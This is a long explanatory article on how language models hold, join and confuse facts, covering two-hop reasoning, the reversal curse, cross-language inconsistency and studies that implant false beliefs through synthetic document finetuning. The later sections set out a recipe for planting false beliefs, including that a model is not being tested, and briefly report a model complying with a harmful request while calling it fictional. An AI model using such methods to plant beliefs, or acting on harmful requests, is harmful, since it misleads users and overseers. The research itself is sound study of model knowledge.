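| Temporal | 2,495 | 61.0% | 51.6% | 44.8% |
| Disputable | 694 | 63.8% | 62.5% | 59.5% |

Static facts were the easiest to change in all three models. Marjanović and colleagues attribute this to the weights containing competing versions of the other facts. That explanation is uncertain, because without a passage the models answered only 7% to 13% of the static and temporal questions correctly. They may have had no correct version stored for most questions. Repeated answers to the same question also did not consistently vary more for temporal or disputable facts than for static ones. Edit counts are an imperfect measure of change, since an editor may be fixing a mistake in the database.

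*Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer* (Hossain, Saha and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence that models store both versions of facts that have changed. The study collected 8,746 changes of office-holder from 2010 to 2024, including heads of state, chief executives and sports coaches. It tested four models without fine-tuning them, and counted a conflict only if the model favoured the old office-holder when the question had no date and the new one when it did. Of the facts for which a model could produce the new name, 4.1% to 10.3% were conflicts.

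In the three larger models, conflicts were most common for offices that changed hands in 2020 or 2021. This may be because the new names appeared less often in the training data, which the developers collected soon after the change.

Here, patching activations from the dated question into a single layer changed the preferred answer in 72% to 85% of cases, compared with 14% to 43% in the tests on real subjects by Pham and colleagues. But this test was easier, because Hossain and colleagues replaced the whole residual stream, which contains everything the earlier layers have added, while Pham and colleagues replaced only the output of one attention layer. As in the biography experiments, the most effective layers were in the later part of the network.

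Adding a date to the start of the question was much simpler and also worked, producing the new name in 61% to 81% of the conflicts. Detecting the conflicts automatically was harder. Probes trained to do so scored between 0.47 and 0.66, close to chance. A chatbot's developer could skip detection by adding the current date to every prompt, but that would not help with Cavalli's universities, because no date separates the two versions.

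## Facts that a model knows but does not join

Niels Cavalli's two biographies disagreed about a single detail. A model can also learn several details that no document disputes, but that cannot all be true. Suppose that three training documents each contain one statement about the painter Anna Weir or her teacher:

- Anna Weir was born in 1948.
- Weir learned to paint from Paul Orme.
- Paul Orme died in 1941.

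A model that learns all three will name Orme when a user asks who taught Weir. It will also give the correct years for Weir's birth and Orme's death when asked. Those dates show that Orme could not have taught Weir, but the model may never compare them.

The training loss does little to make the model do so, because it penalises each prediction separately. A model that puts 99% on each of these answers gets a penalty of 0.01 at each position, with no extra penalty for the clash between them. The clash would affect the loss only if a document depended on it, such as an article arguing that somebody else must have taught Weir.

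To detect the problem, a model has to combine facts it learned separately. Researchers usually test this ability with two-hop questions, which require chaining two facts.

### A friend's birthday

Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, give a simple example:

1. "Who is Zinedine's closest friend?" The answer is Thierry.
2. "When was Thierry born?" The answer is a date.
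3. "When was Zinedine's closest friend born?" The answer is the same date, but the question does not mention Thierry.

Thierry is the "bridge" between the two facts. If a model answers 97% of each kind of single-fact question correctly and can combine the answers, it should get about 94% of the chained questions right (0.97 × 0.97). In the experiment, models with about 97% accuracy on single facts got about 1% of the chained questions right.

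The researchers trained small models from scratch on biographies of 100,000 invented people. Each person had six attributes, such as a birthday and an employer, plus one friend and one enemy. For half of the experimental design, the researchers also wrote texts that combined two facts, but only about people in an "exposed" group. The remaining people appeared only in ordinary biographies, and their friends and enemies came from the same unexposed group. The researchers then fine-tuned each model on two-hop questions about three-quarters of the exposed people and tested it on everyone else.

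| Combined texts in pretraining | Two-hop accuracy, exposed people | Two-hop accuracy, unexposed people |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences that name the friend | 2% | 2% |
| Sentences that leave out the friend's name | 54% | 1% |
| Both kinds, as sentences and as structured data | 76% | 1% |

None of the nine formats the researchers tried helped with unexposed people. The 76% may not reflect reasoning, because a sentence that gives the birthday of "Zinedine's closest friend" without naming him states the combined fact outright, and the model may have stored it as a third fact. Karmim and colleagues similarly conclude that the extra text taught associations about particular people rather than a general method of combining facts. Accuracy on questions that needed three facts stayed at 1% to 2% in every format.

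The largest of these models had 774 million weights. Unlike the invented biographies, a long real article may mention a person, a friend and the friend's birthday within a few paragraphs. The researchers leave open whether this would give a model enough practice at joining facts.

Evidence from larger models suggests that learning facts from ordinary text does help models combine them. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) fine-tuned models including GPT-4o on invented facts. The models failed to combine two invented facts, but could combine an invented fact with a real one they already knew. Real facts usually appear in many contexts during pretraining, which may make them easier to combine with other facts.

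### ImplicitHop

*ImplicitHop* (Detkov, Karish and colleagues, October 2026) makes the most direct comparison between facts in a model's memory and facts in its prompt. It uses real facts from Wikidata, in questions such as "In what year was the director of Jaws born?" The researchers built 200 chains of each length from one to six facts, and tested open models with reasoning switched off, so that each model had to answer without writing any intermediate steps.

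The same chains appeared under three conditions:

- From memory, the prompt contained only the question. The researchers first asked about every fact in the chain separately, and dropped the chain for any model that got one wrong.
- In the prompt under invented names, the model received all the facts it needed but could not use its memory. The researchers mixed in 16 irrelevant chains with the same kinds of facts.
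- In the prompt under real names, the model could use both.

The three models reported in detail (versions of DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron) knew every fact, but from memory they correctly answered 37% to 64% of the questions that required joining two facts. They answered all of these questions correctly when the prompt contained the facts under invented names. With three facts in the prompt, they answered at least 94% correctly. From memory, they answered at most 12% of four-fact questions correctly.

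Models can fail to join facts even when the prompt supplies them. With six facts, accuracy was 4% to 29% with invented names, 2% to 6% from memory, and 36% to 71% when the prompt gave the real names. In a second test, the prompt described a network of 50 to 60 points as a list of links. Models named a direct neighbour of a given point correctly 99% to 100% of the time, but a point exactly two links away only 9% to 40% of the time. The networks had about three links per point, so a random guess would succeed about one time in seven. This task is harder than following a chain about a film director, because each point has several neighbours and the model has to rule out points that are also directly linked.

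Small models may fail to follow even a short chain of facts in the prompt. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) describes a test with three people's birth years, three statements that somebody was born in the same year as one of those people, and a question about one of the years. Guessing gives 33.3% accuracy. Models with 8 billion weights, trained on a trillion tokens, reached about 50% at best, and most of their advantage over guessing disappeared when the researchers added 500 tokens of unrelated text.

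Models score higher from memory on other tests, partly because some questions can be answered without the second step. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues give the example of a question asking which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. A model might correctly answer "the United States" just because Johansson's name often appears near that country's. ImplicitHop removes many such questions by excluding chains in which Wikidata directly links two entities that are not neighbours in the chain.

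This may explain a large difference in results. *Layer-Order Inversion* (Liu, Liu et al., 2026) used an older set of questions without this filter. Llama 3, with only 8 billion weights, correctly answered 41% of the four-fact questions for which it knew all four facts. The much larger models in ImplicitHop answered at most 12% correctly.

Newer models seem better at joining facts. *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, a post on the forum LessWrong, tests questions such as which element's atomic number equals the age at which Nikola Tesla died. Tesla died at 86, so the answer is radon. Without written reasoning, GPT-4 answered 9.7% of the two-hop questions correctly, Claude Opus 4 answered 31% and Gemini 3 Pro answered 60%. Gemini's score is less certain because Google offers no way to switch off its reasoning, so the test had to discourage it indirectly. Progress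 was uneven, since Opus 4 did better than the later Opus 4.5. All the models scored at or near chance on four-hop questions.

### When the second fact is in the wrong layer

A model may fail to use a fact that it can state when asked because, at any one position in the text, it cannot go back to an earlier layer. To answer the question about Zinedine's friend in one pass, it has to identify Thierry in the lower layers and look up his birthday in the layers above. But if the model learned to retrieve Thierry's birthday in the lower layers, those layers have already run by the time it identifies him.

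In August 2026, Zhang, Wang and colleagues tested this explanation with an eight-layer model (*Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*). They trained it on 40,000 single facts about 2,000 abstract entities, written as symbols to exclude any earlier knowledge. They also used 95% of these facts to build two-hop training examples. The other 5% appeared only as single facts.

| Facts that also appeared in two-hop training | Ordinary model | Looped model |
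|---|---|---|
| Both | 100% | 100% |
| Only the second fact | Improved late in training | 97% |
| Only the first fact | Near chance | 97% |
| Neither | Near chance | 84% |

The most important factor was whether the model's training had included examples that used the second fact as a second step. This also fits the friend's birthday experiment, where the unexposed people never appeared in combined texts.

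The researchers used the logit lens to show that the bridge entity could be identified by layer 5. They then tested how well a simple linear formula could predict the model's final-layer state from its state at layer 5. For single facts, the prediction was almost perfect, so the upper layers were mostly passing on an answer that the lower layers had already found. The formula fitted much less well for two-hop questions, where the upper layers had to do further computation that single-fact training had not prepared them for.

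The looped model in the table tests the explanation and is also a possible repair. Its top four layers share their weights with its bottom four, so the model can look up the same facts a second time. In a version trained on real facts in ordinary language, it scored 79% when only the first fact had appeared in two-hop training, and 66% when neither had. The repair therefore works less well outside the symbolic setting. It also requires a different network design, so a developer can't simply add it to an existing model.

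The layer-order explanation fits two-hop questions better than longer ones. Liu and colleagues inserted internal states from Llama 3 and an older model, GPT-J, into another prompt to see which names the model would produce. With two hops, the bridge emerged in an earlier layer than the final answer, as the explanation predicts. With four hops, the order reversed. In Llama 3, the final answer was readable from about layer 4 on average, and the first bridge only from between layers 5 and 6.

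A model that worked strictly one step at a time could not reach the last answer before the first. Liu and colleagues propose that the lower layers recall many related facts at once, including possible final answers, and that later attention layers select among them. If so, a model can fail a chained question because it doesn't recall the right fact strongly enough in that context, or because its later layers don't select that fact. Liu and colleagues tested only two fairly small models, and reading a name from a model's internal state does not prove that the model used it.

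The LessWrong post gives another reason to doubt that layer order is the whole problem. Adding the numbers from 1 to 300 after the question, as meaningless text, raised Gemini 3 Pro's two-hop score from 46% to 60% and Opus 4's from 17% to 31%. The extra text gives a model more positions at which to compute but no additional layers, so it shouldn't help much if the only obstacle is that the second fact is stored too early in the network.

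### The reversal curse

In 2023, Berglund and colleagues reported that models trained on statements of the form "A is B" failed to learn "B is A", which they named the reversal curse. A model trained on "Anna Weir's teacher was Paul Orme" may name Orme as her teacher but fail to name Weir when a user asks whom Orme taught.

This is understandable given how language models predict text. In that sentence, the model learns to predict "Paul Orme" after "Anna Weir" but never has to predict "Anna Weir" after "Paul Orme", so the loss does not reward learning the link from Orme to Weir.

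Later work supports this explanation. *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) used controlled data to separate the effects of word order from those of meaning. Its models learned that one relation was the inverse of another, and the reversal failure came mainly from word order in the training text. When that text included facts in both orders, accuracy was nearly identical in the two directions. The study also points to evidence that diffusion language models, which do not generate text strictly from left to right, are less sensitive to reversal.

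The name "reversal curse" can also mislead, because swapping the two halves of a true statement can make it false, so a model that reversed every sentence it read would make new mistakes. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) therefore defines the task in terms of a relation and its proper inverse, such as "teacher of" and "student of".

The web usually contains facts about famous people in both orders, so the problem matters most for obscure facts. The problem also makes some contradictions harder to find. A model that starts from Orme's death in 1941 may be unable to recall that Weir was supposedly his student, even though it recalls this easily when asked about Weir.

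### The same question in another language

Language can separate facts in a similar way. A German website may report who dubs Brad Pitt's films into German, while almost no Japanese website does. A person who spoke both languages could read the fact in German and state it in Japanese.

In *ECLeKTic*, Goldman, Shaham and colleagues (2025) tested whether models can use facts learned in one language to answer questions in another. They found Wikipedia articles that existed in only one of 12 languages, wrote 384 questions from them, and translated each question into the other 11 languages. The models answered without access to the articles. When GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Pro knew a fact in the original language, they also answered correctly in another language about two-thirds of the time. Four smaller open models did so 17% to 40% of the time.

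Transfer was easier between languages with the same script. For Gemini 2.0 Pro, transfer ranged from 23.5% from Portuguese to Japanese to 100% from German to Indonesian. In a family of Qwen models, larger versions knew more facts, but the share they could transfer barely grew above 14 billion weights. The test assumes that a fact missing from one language's Wikipedia is also rare in the rest of that language's training text, which will not always be true. The models are from 2024 and early 2025, so the exact figures are out of date.

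In this test, the model usually lacks an answer in the second language, but questions about territorial disputes can produce two incompatible answers. *This Land is {Your, My} Land* (Li, Haider and Callison-Burch, 2023) introduced BorderLines, a set of questions about 251 disputed territories, written in the languages of the countries that claim them. When asked in Russian which country Crimea belongs to, GPT-4 chose Russia and noted that other countries recognise Crimea as Ukrainian. When asked in Ukrainian, it chose Ukraine and noted that the annexation was illegal.

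GPT-4 had learned about rival claims to the same territories, and the language of the question affected which country it named. Across the territories that one country clearly controls, it named that country 76.9% of the time in the country's own language and 63.2% in the languages of rival claimants. Telling the model to answer as a UN peacekeeper reduced the difference to about 7 percentage points, and telling it to answer as a citizen of the claimant country increased it to about 20. The questions were machine-translated, so translation errors may account for some of the inconsistency.

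In *Same question, different history* (June 2026), Guey, Zhang and colleagues found a milder effect in newer models. They asked 11 models about 21 disputed inventions in 12 languages. When asked about the radio in Russian, the models named Alexander Popov in 85% of their answers, compared with about half in other languages. Nearly every answer about the radio, in every language, named Guglielmo Marconi, Popov's better-known rival. Asking in Chinese raised mentions of Bi Sheng, an early inventor of movable type, by 19 percentage points.

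Only 4.6% of the answers presented one inventor as settled fact without mentioning a rival. The models were therefore mostly leaving out a claimant they could name when asked in the language associated with that person, rather than asserting opposite claims in different languages. This omission is closer to the failure in ECLeKTic.

Models also accept false statements more readily in some languages than in others. In *SWORD*, Park, Kang and colleagues (2026) took 500 true statements from Wikidata, made four false versions of each, and translated them into eight languages. A Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion weights accepted true statements slightly more often in Korean than in German (88.4% against 85.4%), so a test with only true statements would have shown no problem in Korean. But the model was much worse at rejecting false statements in Korean. The gap between Western and East Asian languages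 reached 28 percentage points in some models. One likely reason is that the model tends to answer "true" in Korean when it is unsure. Gemini 2.5 Flash and two Qwen models did not show this pattern.

Retrieval can remove some of these differences, because the model no longer has to find the fact in its weights. *Where's Waldo?* (Ki, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models, including GPT-5.5, on pairs of Wikipedia documents, one in English and one in French, Chinese, Japanese, Korean or Bengali. When only the non-English document contained the answer, the five closed models generally found it whichever language the question was in, while the three smaller open models did so less reliably.

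When the two documents disagreed, all eight models tended to follow the one in the language of the question. In one version, the English document gave the original fact and the document in the other language gave a false one. GPT-5.5 answered with the original fact 76.5% of the time when the question was in English, but 20.4% when it was in the other language. Both documents were in the prompt each time, so the model had the information to report the disagreement.

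A chatbot with web search may never retrieve the other account. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, tested DeepSeek with a Mandarin question about Taiwan's president. DeepSeek's answer made a false claim about a petition and cited the Mandarin site of Sputnik, a Russian state outlet, to support it.

Training models to be consistent across languages has had mixed results. *PolyFact* (von Rad, Arts and colleagues, 2026) compared several methods on 60,000 facts in 12 languages. Ordinary fine-tuning gave the highest accuracy on questions like those in training but not the most consistent answers. The gains from the method that improved consistency most did not carry over to freely written answers. A third method, which rewarded a model for its answers across several languages together, transferred best to freely written answers and to new languages.

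### What written-out reasoning can repair

Most of the memory tests above required an immediate answer, but many current chatbots write out intermediate steps first, a technique called chain of thought. This changes a two-hop question considerably:

1. The model writes that Zinedine's closest friend is Thierry.
2. The name Thierry is now part of the text, so the model processes it from the first layer onwards.
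3. The model looks up Thierry's birthday as an ordinary single fact.

When a model writes out its steps, the second fact no longer has to be available in the upper layers. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, models that could not combine two invented facts without writing out the steps did well when they could write them. The answer still depends on both lookups, so a wrong name in the first step will usually give a wrong date in the second.

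Reasoning can help even with a question about a single fact. According to *Thinking to Recall* (2026), reasoning lets models give correct answers that they would almost never reach without it. The study identifies two causes. The extra tokens give the model room for more computation regardless of their content, much as counting to 300 did. Writing down related facts also makes the right answer easier to retrieve, and answers were more accurate when those facts were true.

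Reasoning can't retrieve a fact that a model never learned, but the model may be able to infer the answer from other facts. In an example from *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026), a model might recall that the band Oasis formed in Manchester, that the Boardwalk was a famous club there in the 1990s, and that the club hosted new bands, and so conclude that Oasis played at the Boardwalk. The conclusion is correct, but those facts only make it likely. The same kind of reasoning could lead a model to conclude wrongly that another Manchester band played there.

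Recognizing when to look for a second fact is harder. The question about Zinedine's friend cannot be answered without one, and its wording makes that clear. "Who taught Anna Weir?" appears to need only one fact, so a model can answer "Orme" and write several sentences about his style without checking when he died.

Checking every combination of facts is not practical either. A model that knows 1,000 facts about painters could form 499,500 pairs, and checking pairs would still miss the Weir contradiction, which involves three facts. The model would need a way to select dates for checking when one person supposedly taught another. People who study art history learn to do this, and a model might too, but it would need training that rewarded the check.

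Some evidence suggests that models do not search their memories well unless prompted to. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) found that telling reasoning models to think step by step slightly improved their recall of facts, by 1.1 to 1.3 percentage points for one OpenAI model, but did not help with mathematics. The models already used their reasoning well for mathematics, but less well for recalling facts. Further training that rewarded correct answers improved their recall.

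ECLeKTic measured how much help a model needs by giving Gemini 2.0 Flash increasingly detailed hints about where to find a fact that it knew in another language.

| Help in the prompt | Facts transferred |
|---|---|
| None | 62.3% |
| A general hint to use knowledge from another language | 64.4% |
| The name of that language | 70.0% |
| The title of the Wikipedia article as well | 75.8% |
| The article's text, in the original language | 96.0% |

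The general hint made almost no difference. The model did better when the prompt specified where to look, although an article's title may also reveal part of the answer. The models that Pradhan and Goley tested likewise needed specific instructions before they checked a source's statistics.

None of these experiments measures how often a reasoning model checks its own answer against other facts without being asked. A test could use cases like Weir's, in which a model knows two dates that rule out its answer to a third question. Researchers would ask only the third question and check whether either date appears in the model's reasoning.

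## False facts implanted by training

Models often fail to connect facts they learned separately, so a false fact might stay isolated and affect little else. Researchers can test this by implanting a falsehood and checking which of the model's other answers change. They create all the documents that teach the falsehood, so they know exactly what the model read about it, which nobody knows for the phrase "vegetative electron microscopy".

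The usual method for implanting a false fact is synthetic document finetuning (SDF), further training on machine-written documents that all assume a chosen claim. Safety researchers use it to study how a model behaves when it holds a false belief, for example that nobody is testing it. Anthropic also uses SDF to align its Claude models, training them on documents that reflect the principles it has published for them.

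### Implanting a claim about cakes

One of the false claims in *Believe It or Not* is that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F (232°C) instead of 350°F (177°C). The researchers implanted each claim as follows:

1. Write a description, several paragraphs long, of a world in which the claim is true, including reasons for it and consequences of it.
2. Have a language model list types of document, such as textbooks and news articles, propose specific documents of each type, and write them. This produces 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens each.
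3. Have a language model criticise and revise every document.
4. Put the same short tag at the start of each document, and add 40,000 ordinary web pages.
5. Fine-tune the model to predict all of this text except the tag.

Without the tag and the web pages, the model tended to mention the claim in answers to unrelated questions. The tag gives the model a cue for when to bring up the subject, so it can learn the claim without mentioning it everywhere. Generating the documents costs about $80 per claim.

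When the researchers replaced the varied documents with 40,000 paraphrases of the original description, the model did about as well on direct questions but much worse when it had to apply the claim elsewhere. This makes sense if models store a fact in a partly separate way for each format, as the experiments on six question formats suggested.

The researchers compared SDF with prompting and direct editing, which take less compute. For prompting, Claude wrote 20 instructions designed to convince the model of the claim, and the researchers kept the most effective one. For direct editing, they used AlphaEdit, a program that treats part of the network as a lookup table and changes the entry linking a subject to a fact, in this case from 350°F to 450°F. AlphaEdit works on single short statements, so the researchers had to split each description into many statements, which put AlphaEdit at a disadvantage.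 Giving it more versions of each statement did not help.

### Using the claim and defending it

*Believe It or Not* defines belief depth as the degree to which an implanted claim behaves like knowledge from pretraining. The researchers implanted 24 false claims, mostly in a Llama model with 70 billion parameters. They measured depth by whether the model used the claim in related tasks, how well the claim resisted challenge, and how similar it was to real knowledge inside the network.

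To test whether the model used the false claim, the researchers gave it tasks that depended on the claim without asking about it. For the cake claim, the model had to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for commercial bakeries, and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how fast hot ovens wear out. Another model judged whether each answer fitted the false claim or the truth. The researchers left out unclear answers, so the results cover only answers that clearly fitted one or the other.

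Both prompting and SDF passed this test for most claims. Direct editing mostly failed, often changing one consequence of a claim but not the others. Some SDF claims affected answers on distantly related topics. For example, a model trained on a false law of gravity changed its estimate of how likely astronomers were to find planets around other stars. The SDF models gave the false answers just as often in Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Korean, although all the training documents were in English. Models transferred facts between languages much less reliably in the ECLeKTic test, perhaps because they had not seen each fact in thousands of documents.

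Researchers at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, had more trouble. In their experiments, described in *Practical learnings from synthetic document finetuning* (Højmark and Scheurer, 2026), models often recalled an implanted fact when asked but did not use it in later tasks. For example, documents saying that EU regulators prefer cautious programming might have no effect when a model rewrites a particular company's software. Documents about that exact kind of job worked better. The researchers also left out the tag, and sometimes the web pages, to make the fact more prominent. How widely a model applies an implanted fact therefore depends partly on how the model is trained.

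Prompting and SDF gave different results when the researchers tested how well the false claim resisted challenge. In one test, they told the model that it had just learned something false and should answer from common sense. In another, they asked it to find the mistake in a text that assumed the claim. In a third, a second model argued against the claim for four turns.

One false claim the researchers implanted was that Kansas voters narrowly approved an amendment in August 2022 to remove abortion protections from the state constitution. In fact, 59% of voters rejected it. The prompted model repeated the false result at first, but gave the true one when asked to find the mistake. The SDF model maintained throughout its debate that the amendment had passed, and attributed the narrow margin to high turnout in rural counties.

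Longer reasoning made little difference either. The researchers gave a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model up to about 1,200 tokens to reason with and told it to look for contradictions. It changed its position partway through in at most 10% of cases. On the cake question, it noted that 350°F was common advice and still chose 450°F. A model can therefore consider the correct answer and reject it, which is a different failure from never retrieving it.

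### Reading truth from a model's activations

The third measure uses a truth probe, which tries to tell from a model's activations whether it treats a statement as true. *What Happens When You Train Models on False Facts?*, a post on LessWrong, describes one of the simplest designs. The researcher runs the model on many true and false statements, averages the activations for each group, and subtracts one average from the other:

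w = (average for true statements) − (average for false statements)

The result, w, is a direction that points from "false" towards "true". For a new statement with activations x, the probe multiplies the matching numbers in w and x, adds the products, and converts the total to a score between 0 and 1:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−w·x))

Real models have thousands of activations at each layer, but suppose each statement had only two, measured relative to the overall average. If true statements average (1, 0.5) and false ones (−1, −0.5), then w is (2, 1). A new statement with activations (0.8, 0.2) has a total of 2 × 0.8 + 1 × 0.2 = 1.8 and a score of 0.86, so the probe labels it true.

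*Believe It or Not* used a related design, with a probe trained on general-knowledge questions. The researchers counted a success only if the probe labelled the false claim true and the real fact false. Both prompting and SDF usually passed this test, except with the most absurd claims. But the prompted models had given up their claims when challenged, so passing isn't enough to show deep belief. The probe may partly detect which answer fits the current prompt.

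The researchers therefore built a stricter probe. They implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in a model with 8 billion weights, and also used 20 facts they had not implanted. They trained the probe on 59 of the 60 topics and tested it on the remaining one. They included implanted true facts so that the probe could not succeed just by recognising traces of synthetic documents. The probe detected most of the falsehoods but missed the most plausible ones.

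A difference detected by the probe does not prove that the model disbelieves a claim. The probe seemed to rely partly on how normal a statement was, and the synthetic documents used words expressing surprise more often than ordinary web pages do. Asking the models whether they had any surprising beliefs often revealed the implanted claim.

### Which falsehoods stay brittle

The researchers sorted the claims into four groups by plausibility.

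| Group | Example | Result of SDF |
|---|---|---|
| Events after the model's training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join the BRICS group in January 2025 | The stricter probe missed every claim |
| Earlier events | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to the LIV tour in 2022 | Mostly withstood challenge; the probe missed 3 of 5 claims |
| Subtle technical errors | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air | Mostly withstood challenge, but the probe detected them |
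| Egregious errors | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Often gave way, and the probe detected them |

The gravity claim shows how an absurd belief can be brittle. Gravity actually weakens with the square of distance, but the model used the false law to solve physics problems. It still identified that law as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. It had learned to give the false answer in some contexts without losing the true one, much as a model might give Anna Weir's birthplace as Leeds or Hull depending on the wording.

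A likely reason is that earlier training competes with the implanted claim. Pretraining includes a huge amount of text that depends on the correct law of gravity, but nothing about events after the data ends. Implants tended to be more successful when the model gave the false claim a higher probability before SDF, which supports this explanation. That probability explained about 60% of the variation between claims on most tests.

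The results for recent events need some caution, because even the unmodified model often favoured the false versions. The researchers had chosen surprising real events, such as the fall of the Assad government in Syria, so versions in which they never happened sounded plausible.

Training on more varied documents can partly overcome a claim's implausibility. For one highly implausible claim, the model gave the false answer to 80% of open questions after training on 40,000 different documents, but to only 50% when the researchers repeated 2,000 documents for the same amount of training. In tests on models with 1 billion to 72 billion weights, the larger models accepted the false claims at least as readily as the smaller ones.

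### The credibility of the documents

There was good reason to expect a document's apparent source to affect how much a model learns from it. Krasheninnikov and colleagues found that a model absorbed more from definitions carrying a tag with a reliable record. The effect was stronger in larger models, and they expected it to increase as models and datasets grew. They give the example that a Wikipedia article is likely to be more useful than a 4chan post for predicting other text.

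*Believe It or Not* tested whether the credibility of training documents affects how firmly a model accepts their false claims. One version of the documents attributed the claims to well-known people and institutions, another to believable invented ones, and a third to nobody. The attribution made no clear difference. Replacing technical language with everyday language weakened the model's acceptance of the claims on some tests, but it also made the documents more generic, so lost credibility may not be the reason.

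The researchers put a notice at the top of every document saying that it was synthetic and meant to make language models believe something false. Some versions also listed exactly which parts were untrue. These warnings weakened the model's belief in the egregious claims but had little or no effect on its belief in the others, even though the model could easily tell that the documents were false when asked about them. The jokes in the bixonimania preprints might likewise not have protected a model that trained on enough copies.

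The two sets of results are compatible, because the tags in the earlier experiment had a record of being right or wrong, while the names in the SDF documents had no such record and all 40,000 documents agreed. The effect that Krasheninnikov and colleagues found was also only partial, since their model absorbed some information even from unreliable definitions, which slightly worsened its answers. A source's reputation may help determine which of two conflicting claims a model accepts but have little effect against thousands of documents that all agree. Neither study directly tested the effect of reputation against so many agreeing documents.

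One kind of label that did work was an instruction to pretend the false claim was true. The researchers trained a model on conversations that began with this instruction. When they later removed the instruction, the model no longer asserted the claim. They suggest that the model had learned the claim as part of a role. The notice alone marked the text as false but gave the model no separate role for the claim.

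### Effects on other facts

The LessWrong post measured how implanted claims affected nearby beliefs in two smaller Llama models. For each claim, the post's author wrote 20 statements that should be more likely if the claim were true. For example, if astronomers had discovered a new dwarf planet in 2024, schools might have updated their science curricula in 2025. The table shows the truth probe's average scores before and after SDF.

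| Implanted claim | Weights | The claim itself | Related statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong instructions for baking cakes | 3 billion | 0.27 → 0.80 | 0.48 → 0.75 |
| | 8 billion | 0.09 → 0.47 | 0.47 → 0.45 |
| A new dwarf planet | 3 billion | 0.94 → 0.99 | 0.82 → 0.87 |
| | 8 billion | 0.85 → 0.94 | 0.68 → 0.62 |
| Results in mathematics depend on location | 3 billion | 0.68 → 0.89 | 0.64 → 0.74 |
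| | 8 billion | 0.40 → 0.94 | 0.44 → 0.60 |

In the smaller model, training on the claims consistently affected both related statements and unrelated ones that should have stayed the same. In the larger model, only the claim about mathematics clearly raised the scores of related statements. The scores are rough, since the probe gave the dwarf planet claim a score of 0.94 in the smaller model before any training on it.

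This looks like less spread than in the bakery budget test, possibly because a probe measures the model's reaction to a single statement, while a model estimating a budget can write down the oven temperature and reason from it. Writing the first fact down makes the second step easier, as it does with two-hop questions.

SDF also seemed to weaken the model's general distinction between true and false. In the original 8-billion-weight model, the probe's average scores for simple true and false statements unrelated to the claims differed by 0.88. After training on false claims, this gap fell to between 0.67 and 0.78. The post attributes the drop to the falsehoods, because training on travel bookings or helpful conversations left the gap unchanged. However, training on mathematics problems also reduced it, to 0.75, so some of the drop may come from the text being unfamiliar rather than false.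 Training on synthetic documents about true facts would be a better comparison.

A second test gives stronger evidence that learning one false fact can damage a model's judgement on other subjects. In *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) asked models whether various things were real or fictional, including both real things and inventions that no model could have met before, such as a mineral called orrenite. The original model gave the inventions an average 0.8% probability of being real. The average was 34.3% across 25 models that had each learned one false fact through SDF. These models' confidence in real things did not fall, so they had become more willing to accept unfamiliar names as real.

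### False facts in the prompt

SDF requires a new training run for every claim. In the same study, Sutradhar and Roger tried to train one model to accept any claim placed between two markers in its prompt. They generated about 10,000 false facts and trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on documents that treated those facts as true, with the relevant fact placed before each document. They then gave the model new false facts and counted how often it acted on them without mentioning that they came from the prompt.

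The original model gave the false fact in 9% of its answers to simple questions. This rose to 65% after training on 100 facts and 86% after training on 10,000, or about 10 percentage points for every tenfold increase in the number of facts. When a user objected twice, the trained model kept to the false fact in 47% of conversations, compared with 0.6% for the original. Models trained with ordinary synthetic document finetuning (SDF) resisted the objections better.

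Sutradhar and Roger also used a refined version of the logit lens to find the ten words that a model's activations most strongly suggested while it processed a fact. They counted how many of the ten meant "false", "wrong" or something similar. The original model averaged 0.53 such words for a false fact and 0.01 for a true one. The trained model averaged 0.01 for both. Models with ordinary SDF showed almost no such words for their own implanted fact but averaged 0.32 for other people's false facts, so they could still recognise falsehoods in general.

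The method also did less damage to the model's ability to distinguish real things from invented ones. After training, the model assigned the invented things an 11.6% probability of being real. The training included ordinary questions answered by the original model, which may have limited the side effects.

The results were weaker for a larger model. A Qwen model with 27 billion parameters acted on about 90% of the false facts after training on 1,000 or more, but it did so without citing the prompt in at most 20% of answers. It was mostly following the text it had received, and more capable models may be better at noticing where a claim came from.

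### Is "belief" the right word?

The main reason to call an implanted fact a belief is that the best implants pass many different tests. A model that bakes virtual cakes at 450°F, budgets for worn-out ovens and defends the temperature against objections does most of what people expect of someone who believes cakes should be baked at 450°F. *Believe It or Not* draws on philosophers such as Daniel Dennett, who argued that it is reasonable to attribute a belief to a system when doing so reliably predicts its behaviour.

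The main objection is that a model playing a role might pass the same tests. *How Can You Tell if You've Instilled a False Belief in Your LLM?*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, examined four earlier tests that used open and multiple-choice questions. A Llama model trained on 10,000 documents with a false claim about honey spoiling scored between 48% and 78% on them. The unmodified model scored 100% on all four when told to pretend the claim was true. High scores on these tests can't establish belief, because a model that is only pretending can get them too.

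The newer tests answer part of this objection. In *Believe It or Not*, models told to pretend did well on simple questions but poorly when asked to examine their own reasoning, while SDF models usually kept to the claim. But this shows only that SDF differs from that particular kind of pretence, since a model could also learn a role that includes defending the claim.

The Forum post proposed a higher-stakes test of whether a model would act on a false belief when doing so conflicted with its training to avoid harm. The test used the claim that bleach is a good sports drink and asked the model for advice on behalf of users who planned to drink it undiluted. The results did not separate belief from pretence as hoped, possibly because the fine-tuned model had not learned the claim well. Harmful behaviour doesn't rule out role-play either, since in another informal test DeepSeek R1 complied with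 a harmful request even though its reasoning described the setting as fictional.

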